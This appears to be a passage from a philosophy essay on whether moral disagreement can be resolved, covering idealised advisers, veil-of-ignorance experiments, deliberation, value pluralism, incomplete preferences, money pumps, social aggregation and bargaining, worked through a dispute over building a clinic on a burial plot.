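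Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without admiring any of them, and Smith thinks we can likewise rank agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do. An agent is less reliable if its success depends on luck, such as its future self not undoing its plans or other agents staying out of the way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone doing so.

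Even if this works, ideal agents still have to balance the two desires. Ana could describe the clinic as help, and Ben could describe the broken promise as interference with the families' plans. Ben might also ask why he should care about being an excellent agent, since being an excellent parasite is not admirable.

### Can one mind compare two lives?

Smith's rational people know all the relevant facts, but some facts may be possible to learn only through experience. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that, for this reason, the preferences a person would have if fully informed can't define what is good for them. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of his paper, distinguishes two ways an idealised adviser might learn what different lives are like. A "serial" adviser lives them one after another, while an "amnesia" adviser lives each one without remembering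 the others.

Suppose Ana's serial adviser spends ten years driving a sick parent to hospital and then ten years tending graves. At the graveyard, she will notice which mourners look too ill to be standing in the rain. She can no longer find out what the graves mean to someone who has never done the driving. If she lives the two decades in the opposite order, her years at the graves may affect how she sees the hospital instead, and she may give different advice. Neither order is better justified than the other. The amnesia adviser starts each decade with no memory of the other, but she may favour the clinic after one and the promise after the other. She then needs some further standpoint to choose between her own verdicts.

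Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could occupy such a standpoint. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, explains that someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes. On Rosati's argument, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them.

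Rosati adds that people might not care what such an adviser wanted. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a person's tactless remarks hurt their friends. But a person without empathy may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her objections don't affect theories based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. That is a good defence of the general approach, but it makes convergence less likely, because Ana and Ben may be capable of knowing different things.

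Others reply that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without knowing how it feels. This must sometimes be true. One comment on the forum summary compares a day reading a good book with a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and nobody needs to try both to know which is better. Another comment suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, the two lives are incomparable. The theory could then still be true, but it would no longer give the single answer that Ana and Ben would need.

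Sobel and Rosati wrote about what is good for one person. Their objections also apply to moral views to the extent that those views depend on knowing what something is like, as Ana's and Ben's seem to.

Ordinary people face a version of the same problem. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it permanently changes people, including what they value, in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives becoming a parent and nearly dying as examples. People can't work out by reflection alone what they will care about after having a child, so reflection can't include every experience that might change their minds. A sceptic could say that only shallow values change. Someone who learns to love poetry may have valued pleasure all along and just found a new source of it. This is plausible for poetry but less so for promises, because Ben doesn't keep them for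 enjoyment.

### Too many ideal selves

Anyone describing an ideal self has to choose more than the order of experiences. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, imagines a woman called Greenie who wants health, happiness and meaningful relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a green-technology banker in Brussels or a violent eco-terrorist who finds the work deeply fulfilling. All three ideal selves start from her actual desires, but the biologist and the terrorist would probably horrify each other. Horne concludes that the actual Greenie is free to choose which ideal self to treat as an authority.

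Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, also finds idealisation indeterminate, and worries that it is circular and makes people too passive about their own values. He still thinks people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and can give more or less authority to what various imagined versions of themselves would think. But he doubts that idealisation can provide a privileged standard of value. Ana and Ben might therefore find that one way of reflecting would lead them to the same values, while another, equally defensible, would not. They could then disagree about which to use.

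David Enoch asks why anyone who bases value on desires should idealise those desires. People keep their watches charged because the time doesn't depend on what a watch shows. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, charging it would be pointless. Similarly, giving Ben more information makes obvious sense if there is a fact about promises for him to discover. But then that fact would make his view correct, and agreement between ideal selves would only be evidence that the view was correct.

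### Wide and partial convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suppose that superintelligent AI lets each person simulate millions of years of thought from many starting points. They think even this much reflection is unlikely to lead most people with power to discover the correct moral view and want to act on it, whether or not morality is objective.

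If morality is objective, careful thinkers may well find the truth, but it may be so far from what people want that few act on it. People might also avoid learning it, much as some avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity. If morality isn't objective, people will start from different intuitions and prefer different ways of reflecting, so their values need not converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

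MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people would act on the values they would hold after reflection. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner deserved special treatment.

They set a very demanding standard because they assume only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, two views that differ slightly about which experiences are best can differ enormously about which futures are good. A town deciding where to put a clinic can manage with much rougher agreement, so their pessimism doesn't automatically apply to that decision.

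Forethought is more hopeful about partial convergence. If a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, reached the correct view and cared enough to act on it, they might bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a good society in the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible. If the utilitarians took the other galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. Bargaining works badly when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. Ana and Ben have this problem because they want the same plot of land. Forethought also warns that the bargain could fail if a few people held all the power, or if some groups gained concessions by threatening to do things that others think terrible. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the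 future is 5–10% of what it could be.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Nobody can observe an ideally rational person, but researchers can put ordinary people in conditions that resemble parts of the ideal. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He thought they would choose principles that made the worst-off group as well off as possible. In 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey tested this by asking small groups of students to discuss several principles for distributing income and try to agree on one. The participants knew that the chosen principle would affect their pay and that chance would decide each person's income class.

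An invented example shows how the principles differ. Each society has five equally large classes, with yearly incomes in thousands of dollars:

| Society | Incomes | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Q | 10, 18, 22, 26, 34 | 10 | 22 |
| R | 4, 20, 28, 34, 44 | 4 | 26 |

Rawls's principle selects P, maximising the average selects R, and maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of 10 selects Q. Another principle on offer, maximising the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest, would select P if the limit were 10.

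Most groups chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa later ran the experiment in Poland, where the same principle was the most popular. This agreement is striking, given that people could have argued indefinitely. However, a group that chooses this principle still has to decide how high the floor should be.

What they agreed about is less clear, because the participants were choosing a gamble for themselves, and anyone who dislikes the risk of poverty has a selfish reason to want a floor. The veil also hides only personal stakes, so Ana and Ben would still disagree behind it. A thicker veil could hide their moral views as well, but Ben would have no reason to accept a verdict reached by people who had forgotten his objection.

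In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman used the veil to study moral dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. They first asked some participants what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. If one person's death would save five others, for example, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of being among those saved. Participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. Those who had done the exercise gave more utilitarian answers than those who hadn't. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma, in a policy choice about self-driving cars, and in real donations to a more or less effective charity.

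A group can become more divided as it becomes more utilitarian. If approval of sacrificing one person rises from 30% to 45%, for example, the group moves closer to an even split. In the exercise, people also have to reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, which is how Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism. The experiments are good evidence that this reasoning influences people's judgements, but they can't show that people would choose it after reflecting freely.

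### What discussion changes

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and with experts, and answers the questionnaire again. In a 2013 study, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings of the options before and after such polls. They measured how close the rankings came to being *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

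In the voting cycle described earlier (Ana: A, B, C; Ben: B, C, A; Cleo: C, A, B), each option is somebody's last choice. The options therefore can't be arranged on a line that fits all three rankings, because the middle option on such a line can't be anyone's last choice. Suppose discussion convinces Cleo that B is a compromise between A and C, and she switches to C, B, A. The three still have different favourites, but B now beats each of the other options by two votes to one.

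List and colleagues found that deliberation brought rankings closer to this pattern, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People moved towards a shared understanding of what the issue was about, but they generally came no closer to agreeing on what to do. That shared understanding makes majority voting more coherent even if people's values don't converge.

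Discussion of this kind can't do much more for Ana and Ben. Both already place the small clinic between the full clinic and the untouched land, so their rankings are single-peaked. They understand the choice in the same way, but one most wants the full clinic and the other most wants the land left untouched.

### Agreement that more information would undo

People can also agree because they haven't heard enough. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates six agents discussing three options. With full information, half the agents would rank the options A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Each agent starts with a random share of 90 arguments (30 in favour of each option). The agents then pass arguments to one another, and each judges the options by adding up the weights of the arguments it has heard. They stop if all six have the same favourite.

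Any such agreement depends on ignorance. Suppose that all the arguments together are worth 1.6 to Ana for the full clinic, 1 for the small one and 0.4 for the untouched land, and that the first and last figures are swapped for Ben. If Ana has heard every argument for the small clinic but only a quarter, by weight, of those for the full one, she values the small clinic at 1 and the full one at 0.4. If Ben has heard equally little in favour of leaving the land alone, both will sincerely think the small clinic is best.

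Stein and colleagues compare two styles of argument. "Advocates" usually argue for whatever they currently think is best. "Diplomats" do the same, but never argue for the option their listener likes least. The table shows how often groups reached a consensus in 1,000 runs of each kind:

| Style | Small conflict (full-information values 1.2, 1 and 0.8) | Large conflict (1.6, 1 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
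| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When the conflict is small, the agents' first impressions depend mostly on which arguments they happen to hold. If several agents favour the same option by chance, advocates keep promoting it until everyone is convinced. Diplomats often get stuck because they won't argue for the leading option to an agent who ranks it last. When the conflict is large, most agents start with a fairly accurate idea of what they want. Advocates then strengthen their disagreement, while diplomats who can't mention their favourites tell each other about the second-best option, sometimes until everyone thinks it is the best.

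The agents in this model want what benefits them personally. The same thing could happen with moral views, because it only requires people to weigh the same argument differently. The model is a simulation, so it can't show how often real groups agree this way. Stein and colleagues also decline to call ill-informed consensus bad, since in an emergency deciding with partial knowledge may be better than arguing further.

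### What agreement is evidence of

Smith's original case for convergence relied partly on history. He argued that people have settled moral disputes that once looked hopeless, and that the best explanation is that argument leads them towards the same moral truths. Sobel replies that many successful arguments contained errors, relied on religious authority, or addressed people who were in no position to object. Others succeeded among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, so they may only have shown those people that they agreed. Smith would need historical cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

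Pressure can also produce sincere agreement, even without a better argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church, which defended the practice until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People may also agree only because they haven't had to choose between the things they value. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want a hospital, because health serves both aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare present-day moral views to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are bound to be close together, but their closeness is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles.

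Suppose Ana and Ben talk for a year and both come to support the small clinic. They may have changed their values, grown tired of arguing, or forgotten the arguments for the options they each used to prefer. The council could remind them of those arguments and ask them separately, in private, what they think is right. It could also ask about another promise, where no convenient compromise is available. If they still agreed and could explain why, the council could reasonably think that they had come to share a view about promises.

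Their agreement still wouldn't show that the view is true, because two people from the same town may share biases as well as insights. Smith wanted convergence to support an objective morality, so he needed every possible rational being to agree. But the council could act on what Ana and Ben now share even if people elsewhere would never accept it.

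## What if some values cannot be put on one scale?

Ana and Ben each know what they want, but suppose Cleo has listened to both for a year and still can't decide between building the full clinic and leaving the land untouched. She thinks treating the sick and keeping faith with the dead both matter, but she can't say which matters more here, and more facts about clinics or graves don't help. Expected-utility theory requires her to rank the two options or judge them exactly equally good. Value pluralists think she may be right not to do either.

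Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, held that liberty, equality, justice and mercy often conflict, and that no society can fully realise them all. Bernard Williams denied that any single measure can settle every conflict of values, but he thought reason could settle some. He added that an obligation someone rightly overrides does not simply disappear, so even if Ana is right about the clinic, the town may still owe the families an apology.

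Regret of this kind is weak evidence about how values compare. James Griffin points out that a person may miss what they gave up even when the choice was easy. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate can still be sorry to go without the chocolate.

Pluralists often make three claims together:

- *Plurality*: there are several basic values.
- *No common unit*: nothing such as pleasure or money measures them all.
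- *Gaps*: for some pairs of options, neither is better and they are not equally good.

Expected-utility theory allows Ben to have more than one value, since he can count treatment and promises separately before combining them. He doesn't need a common unit either. His utility of 0.2 for the small clinic describes which gambles he would accept, and doesn't imply that treatment and promises contain different amounts of the same thing. But the theory does require him to rank every gamble. If he could put the outcomes in order but had no view about what chance of saving the plot was worth the compromise, his ranking of gambles would be incomplete.

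Only gaps conflict with the theory, because they break the completeness axiom. Someone who picks a path at random doesn't thereby rank it above the other. This is a problem for the defence of completeness people sometimes give, that everyone has to choose in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage and Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires completeness, and notes that people may fail to compare options because they lack time or because the comparison takes too much computation.

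Gaps that come only from limited time are not a serious objection to the axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson compares a person to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can produce it when needed. Similarly, Cleo could have complete preferences if she would reach a ranking whenever she compared two options. Pluralists who believe in gaps think she could sometimes compare two options for as long as she liked without reaching a ranking.

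### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, even a small improvement to the legal career, such as another $1,000 a year, would make it the better one. But the extra $1,000 doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the original careers were not equally good.

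Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Cleo can apply it to the plot by imagining the clinic with one more bed. If she had thought the clinic and the untouched land equally good, the extra bed should make her prefer the clinic. If she is still as torn as before, her ranking seems to have a gap.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument reveals. Perhaps one career really is better and the person can't tell which, but ignorance alone doesn't explain the whole pattern. Someone choosing between two sealed boxes of banknotes can't tell which holds more, even if a dollar is added to one. An expected-utility maximiser would still have a best estimate for each box, and if the estimates were otherwise equal, the extra dollar would be a good reason to take that box. The $1,000 should work the same way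 for someone who is merely ignorant about careers.

John Broome thinks the cause is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome's main argument relies on a principle that several philosophers have attacked with counterexamples. Others defend the vagueness view because it is simple. Everyone already accepts that words such as "better" have borderline cases, so we may not need another kind of relation between options.

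Ruth Chang proposes that two options can also be "on a par", which means they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. She asks us to compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, and then with that of a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Luke Elson objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

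On the remaining view, the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are neither equal nor on a par. Chang thinks this would leave Cleo unable to make a justified choice. Under Amartya Sen's less demanding account of rational choice, she need only choose an option that isn't worse than any other. If the options were on a par, she could choose either, and Chang adds that she could then create a reason to stick to her choice by committing to it.

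The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If the clinic and the untouched land are on a par, Ana and Ben can both have complete rankings and put these two options in opposite orders without either making a mistake. This would explain why they can't convince each other. But Ben thinks Ana is making a mistake, and he would have to give up that belief to accept the explanation.

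### Money pumps for people with gaps

The main argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump. Suppose Dev has the legal career and ranks it neither above nor below the musical one. He swaps it for the musical career, which he doesn't think is worse. He then swaps that for a legal career paying $1,000 less, which he doesn't think is worse than the musical one. He now has a worse legal career than the one he started with.

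Dev's preferences allowed these swaps but didn't require them. He could have refused the second one, leaving the exploiter with nothing to show for the trouble. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that forces the loss. Dev still has the original legal career, and receives up to four offers in an order he knows in advance. Accepting one ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves him where he started:

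1. The legal career with $1,000 less.
2. The legal career with $2,000 less.
3. The musical career.
4. The musical career with $1,000 less.

Suppose Dev can't rank any of these legal careers against either musical one. He reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer he might accept the worse musical career, since he doesn't rank it below his legal one. To avoid that risk, he should accept the better musical career at the third offer, because refusing can't lead to anything he prefers to it. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between the legal career with $2,000 less and the better musical career, and he might take either. So refusing the first offer might cost him $2,000 and can't lead to anything he prefers to accepting. He accepts, and loses $1,000 that he could have kept by refusing every offer.

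This reasoning assumes that Dev should consider only the options still open to him. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests dropping this assumption and never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, Dev won't accept the fourth offer after refusing the third, or the second after refusing the first. Refusing the first offer therefore leads either to his original career or to the better musical one. Neither is worse than the first offer and one is better, so he should refuse it.

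The policy also never makes Dev act against his preferences, provided that they are transitive and he knows what offers are coming. Suppose the policy stops him taking P because he once turned down Q, which he prefers to P. This would go against his preferences only if he preferred P to the alternative, R. By transitivity, he would then prefer Q to R as well, so everything still available would be worse than Q. Dev would have foreseen this and kept Q.

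Gustafsson objects that options Dev turned down earlier are like sunk costs and shouldn't affect what he does now. Broome is more sympathetic to looking back. He thinks it is puzzling to endorse both swaps at once, but not to make the second after repudiating the first. The policy does make choices path-dependent, since two people with identical preferences and options may have to choose differently because of what each refused earlier. Accepting this to avoid a sure loss seems reasonable, and much less demanding than inventing a ranking. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) goes further and argues that rational preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they meet a weaker consistency condition.

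### Using several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, but a set of functions can. One option counts as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

Suppose Cleo gives the full clinic 10 points for treatment, the small clinic 8, the mobile clinic 3 and the untouched land 0. She thinks breaking the promise outright would take away between 5 and 15 points, and using one corner of the plot would take away 40% as much. The mobile clinic loses no points because it breaks no promise.

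| Option | If the promise is worth 5 | If the promise is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full clinic | 5 | −5 |
| Small clinic | 6 | 2 |
| Mobile clinic | 3 | 3 |
| Land untouched | 0 | 0 |

The small clinic beats both the full clinic and the untouched land in each column and for every value in between. Cleo can therefore reject the two options that Ana and Ben are fighting over, although she can't rank them against each other. As in Raz's example, she can't rank the small clinic against the mobile one either, and making the mobile clinic half a point better wouldn't change that.

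Giving each option a range of scores would lose some of this information. The full clinic's range, −5 to 5, overlaps the small clinic's range, 2 to 6, even though the small clinic is better whatever the promise is worth. Ruth Chang raises a different objection in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, arguing that ranges can't represent parity at all.

Gaps in a ranking are harder to handle when choices involve chance. Suppose plan X gives the small clinic on heads and the mobile clinic on tails, plus a free bench worth 0.1 points either way. Plan Y gives the mobile clinic on heads and the small clinic on tails, with no bench. X has the higher average in both columns, so Cleo's set of functions favours it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't rank X's result above Y's. Caspar Hare, who devised this kind of case, thinks people should choose the plan with the bonus, but the Stanford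 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement among philosophers.

With two people, the problem bears directly on Harsanyi's premises. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider two lotteries over careers. In the first, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and a coin decides which. In the second, heads makes both of them artists, with a slightly better life than in the first lottery, and tails makes both of them bankers. Suppose we can't rank the two careers. One utility function gives an artist 6 and a banker 4, another gives an artist 4 and a banker 6, and the improvement is worth 0.5. The totals for the two people are:

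| Outcome | Function favouring art | Function favouring banking |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery, heads or tails | 10 | 10 |
| Second lottery, heads | 13 | 9 |
| Second lottery, tails | 8 | 12 |
| Second lottery, average | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, because it offers the same chances with a slightly better artist's life. A weak form of the Pareto principle for gambles therefore ranks it higher. But it is hard to see how the second lottery can be better when neither of its outcomes ranks above any outcome of the first, since the two functions rank each pair differently.

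Tarsney and colleagues treat this clash as an argument against gaps. They think anyone who keeps gaps should probably accept that the second lottery is better anyway, which is also how the set of functions ranks it. The problem also arises outside cases with several people. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, a similar clash arises with the independence axiom.

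### Harsanyi's theorem with gaps

A looser form of Harsanyi's result still holds when the council and the citizens each have a set of utility functions. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed that if the council respects the Pareto principle, each of its functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each citizen's set, plus a constant.

Suppose Dev is certain that the promise is worth 5 points, so his utilities match the first column of Cleo's table. If the council gives Dev and Cleo equal weight, it can combine his function with each of hers. The small clinic then scores 12 or 8, and the mobile clinic scores 6 either way. The small clinic ranks first under both combined functions, so the council has a verdict even though Cleo doesn't.

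But the council could also keep just one of these two functions and ignore half of Cleo's uncertainty. Even if every citizen had the same doubts, the Pareto principle would let the council discard them. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) prevent this with another principle in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If no citizen thinks x is at least as good as y, the council mustn't think so either. This applies, for example, when some citizens prefer y and the rest can't decide.

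Suppose there are two outcomes that every citizen's functions rank in the same order. Then a council satisfies this principle if and only if, for every combination of the citizens' functions, its set contains a weighted sum of those functions. If the council also satisfies the ordinary Pareto principle and all the citizens have the same set of functions, the council must have that set too. The weights can differ between combinations, and some can be zero, so the theorem doesn't determine how much each citizen should count.

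McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also give up continuity. In one of their examples, a person finds fame and love only roughly comparable. She can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other. She also cares about money, but only to break ties. Lists of numbers can represent her ranking, and similar lists could represent Ben's strictest view, on which no benefit justifies any risk of breaking the promise. For a finite population, given independence and suitable Pareto conditions, a sum of the individual representations still represents the joint ranking. If one person can't rank two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the council can't rank them either.

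These theorems preserve the addition, but the council may get very few verdicts out of it. Go back to Ana and Ben's original utilities, and suppose the council knows only that Ana's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with Ben getting the rest:

| Option | Ana 0.4, Ben 0.6 | Ana 0.6, Ben 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full clinic | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Small clinic | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Land untouched | 0.60 | 0.40 |

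The council can't rank any of these options against any other. If it follows Sen and accepts any option that isn't worse than another, it may choose any of the three, including the small clinic. But no pair of weights puts the small clinic first. And if the council can also choose a gamble between the other two options, the small clinic is no longer acceptable, because both citizens prefer some such gamble to it.

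### Bargaining

The council could instead ask what Ana and Ben would agree to. The Nash bargaining solution, used above to divide Cleo and Dev's ten tokens, picks the deal with the largest product of people's gains over having no deal, so it doesn't need a shared scale.

Suppose one deal gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, a second gives each of them 5, and both get 0 if they can't agree. The first deal has the higher sum (11 to 10), but the second has the higher product (25 to 10). Doubling all Ben's numbers changes nothing about what he wants, yet the second deal now has the higher sum (15 to 12). It still has the higher product (50 to 20).

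Bargaining is closer to Harsanyi's formula than it looks, because the Nash solution in effect sets the weights in a weighted sum. If Ana and Ben can also gamble between the two deals, the Nash solution is a one-in-eight chance of the first deal and otherwise the second, which is worth 5.625 to Ana and 4.5 to Ben. A weighted sum that counts Ana's unit as 0.8 of Ben's gives this gamble 9 points, and no available option scores higher.

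It chose them partly by what each person can get without a deal. Suppose Ana could get 4 on her own while Ben would still get 0. Her gains are now 6 from the first deal and 1 from the second, so the products are 6 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 5 = 5. The first deal now wins, although neither deal has changed.

In the clinic dispute, this can decide the outcome. If the land stays untouched unless Ana and Ben agree, Ben already has what he most wants and no deal can make him better off. If the county would instead turn the plot into a car park, which both value at 0, a coin toss between the full clinic and the untouched land has a higher product (0.25) than the small clinic (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). The bargaining formula can't determine which starting point is fair, because that depends on the moral question of whether the promise gives Ben a right to insist on the status quo.

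### Moral trade

People can also trade across several issues. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world is better. Neither has to adopt the other's values or say whose values matter more.

Suppose the town will also vote on a free ambulance, and that the ambulance and the full clinic each have an even chance of being approved. Ana values the clinic at 3 and the ambulance at 5 on her own scale. On his, Ben values the clinic at −6 and the ambulance, which he thinks costs too much, at −1. The two votes together have an expected value of 4 for Ana and −3.5 for Ben. If Ana can withdraw the clinic in return for Ben's help in getting the ambulance approved, the result is worth 5 to her and −1 to him. Both gain, regardless of how their units compare.

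Ben might refuse to trade at all. Raz describes people's indignation at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, since that would make anyone who took the offer irrational. Ruth Chang objects that, on Raz's view, whether the two can be compared depends on which social conventions a person has joined. Even so, Ben may feel that someone who treats a promise to the dead as something to trade has already stopped taking it seriously.

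The outcome of a trade also depends on what each person can offer or threaten. Forethought points out that if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her something. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world is worse than if she had never existed. A defence of moral trade therefore needs an account of which offers are legitimate, and of who represents animals and the dead, who have nothing to trade. Given such an account, people could use moral trade where everyone gains and utilitarian aggregation where someone must lose.

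### Overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people with lasting religious and moral differences could share a just society. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own wider view. A religious believer might support freedom of worship because they think God wants sincere faith, and an atheist because they think people should run their own lives.

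Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. The believer and the atheist would each support freedom of worship even if their own side took power. Their agreement also doesn't depend on anyone being wrong about the facts, unlike the spurious unanimity over Mongin's bridge, where people agreed only because they expected incompatible results.

The approach doesn't require anyone to accept value pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* separates the claim that there are many moral values from political views about how far governments may restrict people's freedom to act on their values. Berlin's followers often base their political views on value pluralism, but political liberalism need not depend on it. This makes it easier for Ben to join, since he may think there is one correct answer about promises and he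 knows what it is.

Utilitarians can join the consensus too, if they think stable rights and fair procedures produce the most welfare in practice. The consensus then limits what the town may do without replacing their view of what is best. But Rawls sought agreement only among "reasonable" people, who are willing to cooperate on fair terms with others as free and equal citizens. This is a moral requirement, and someone who thinks the town should obey its priests will reject it.

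Even among reasonable people, the agreement may cover too little to decide the case. Ana and Ben could both support a rule that the town must consult the families before using the burial ground. Ana would support it because betraying the families' trust would cause distress, and Ben because the town owes them that respect. But if the families were divided, the rule would not settle whether the council should build.
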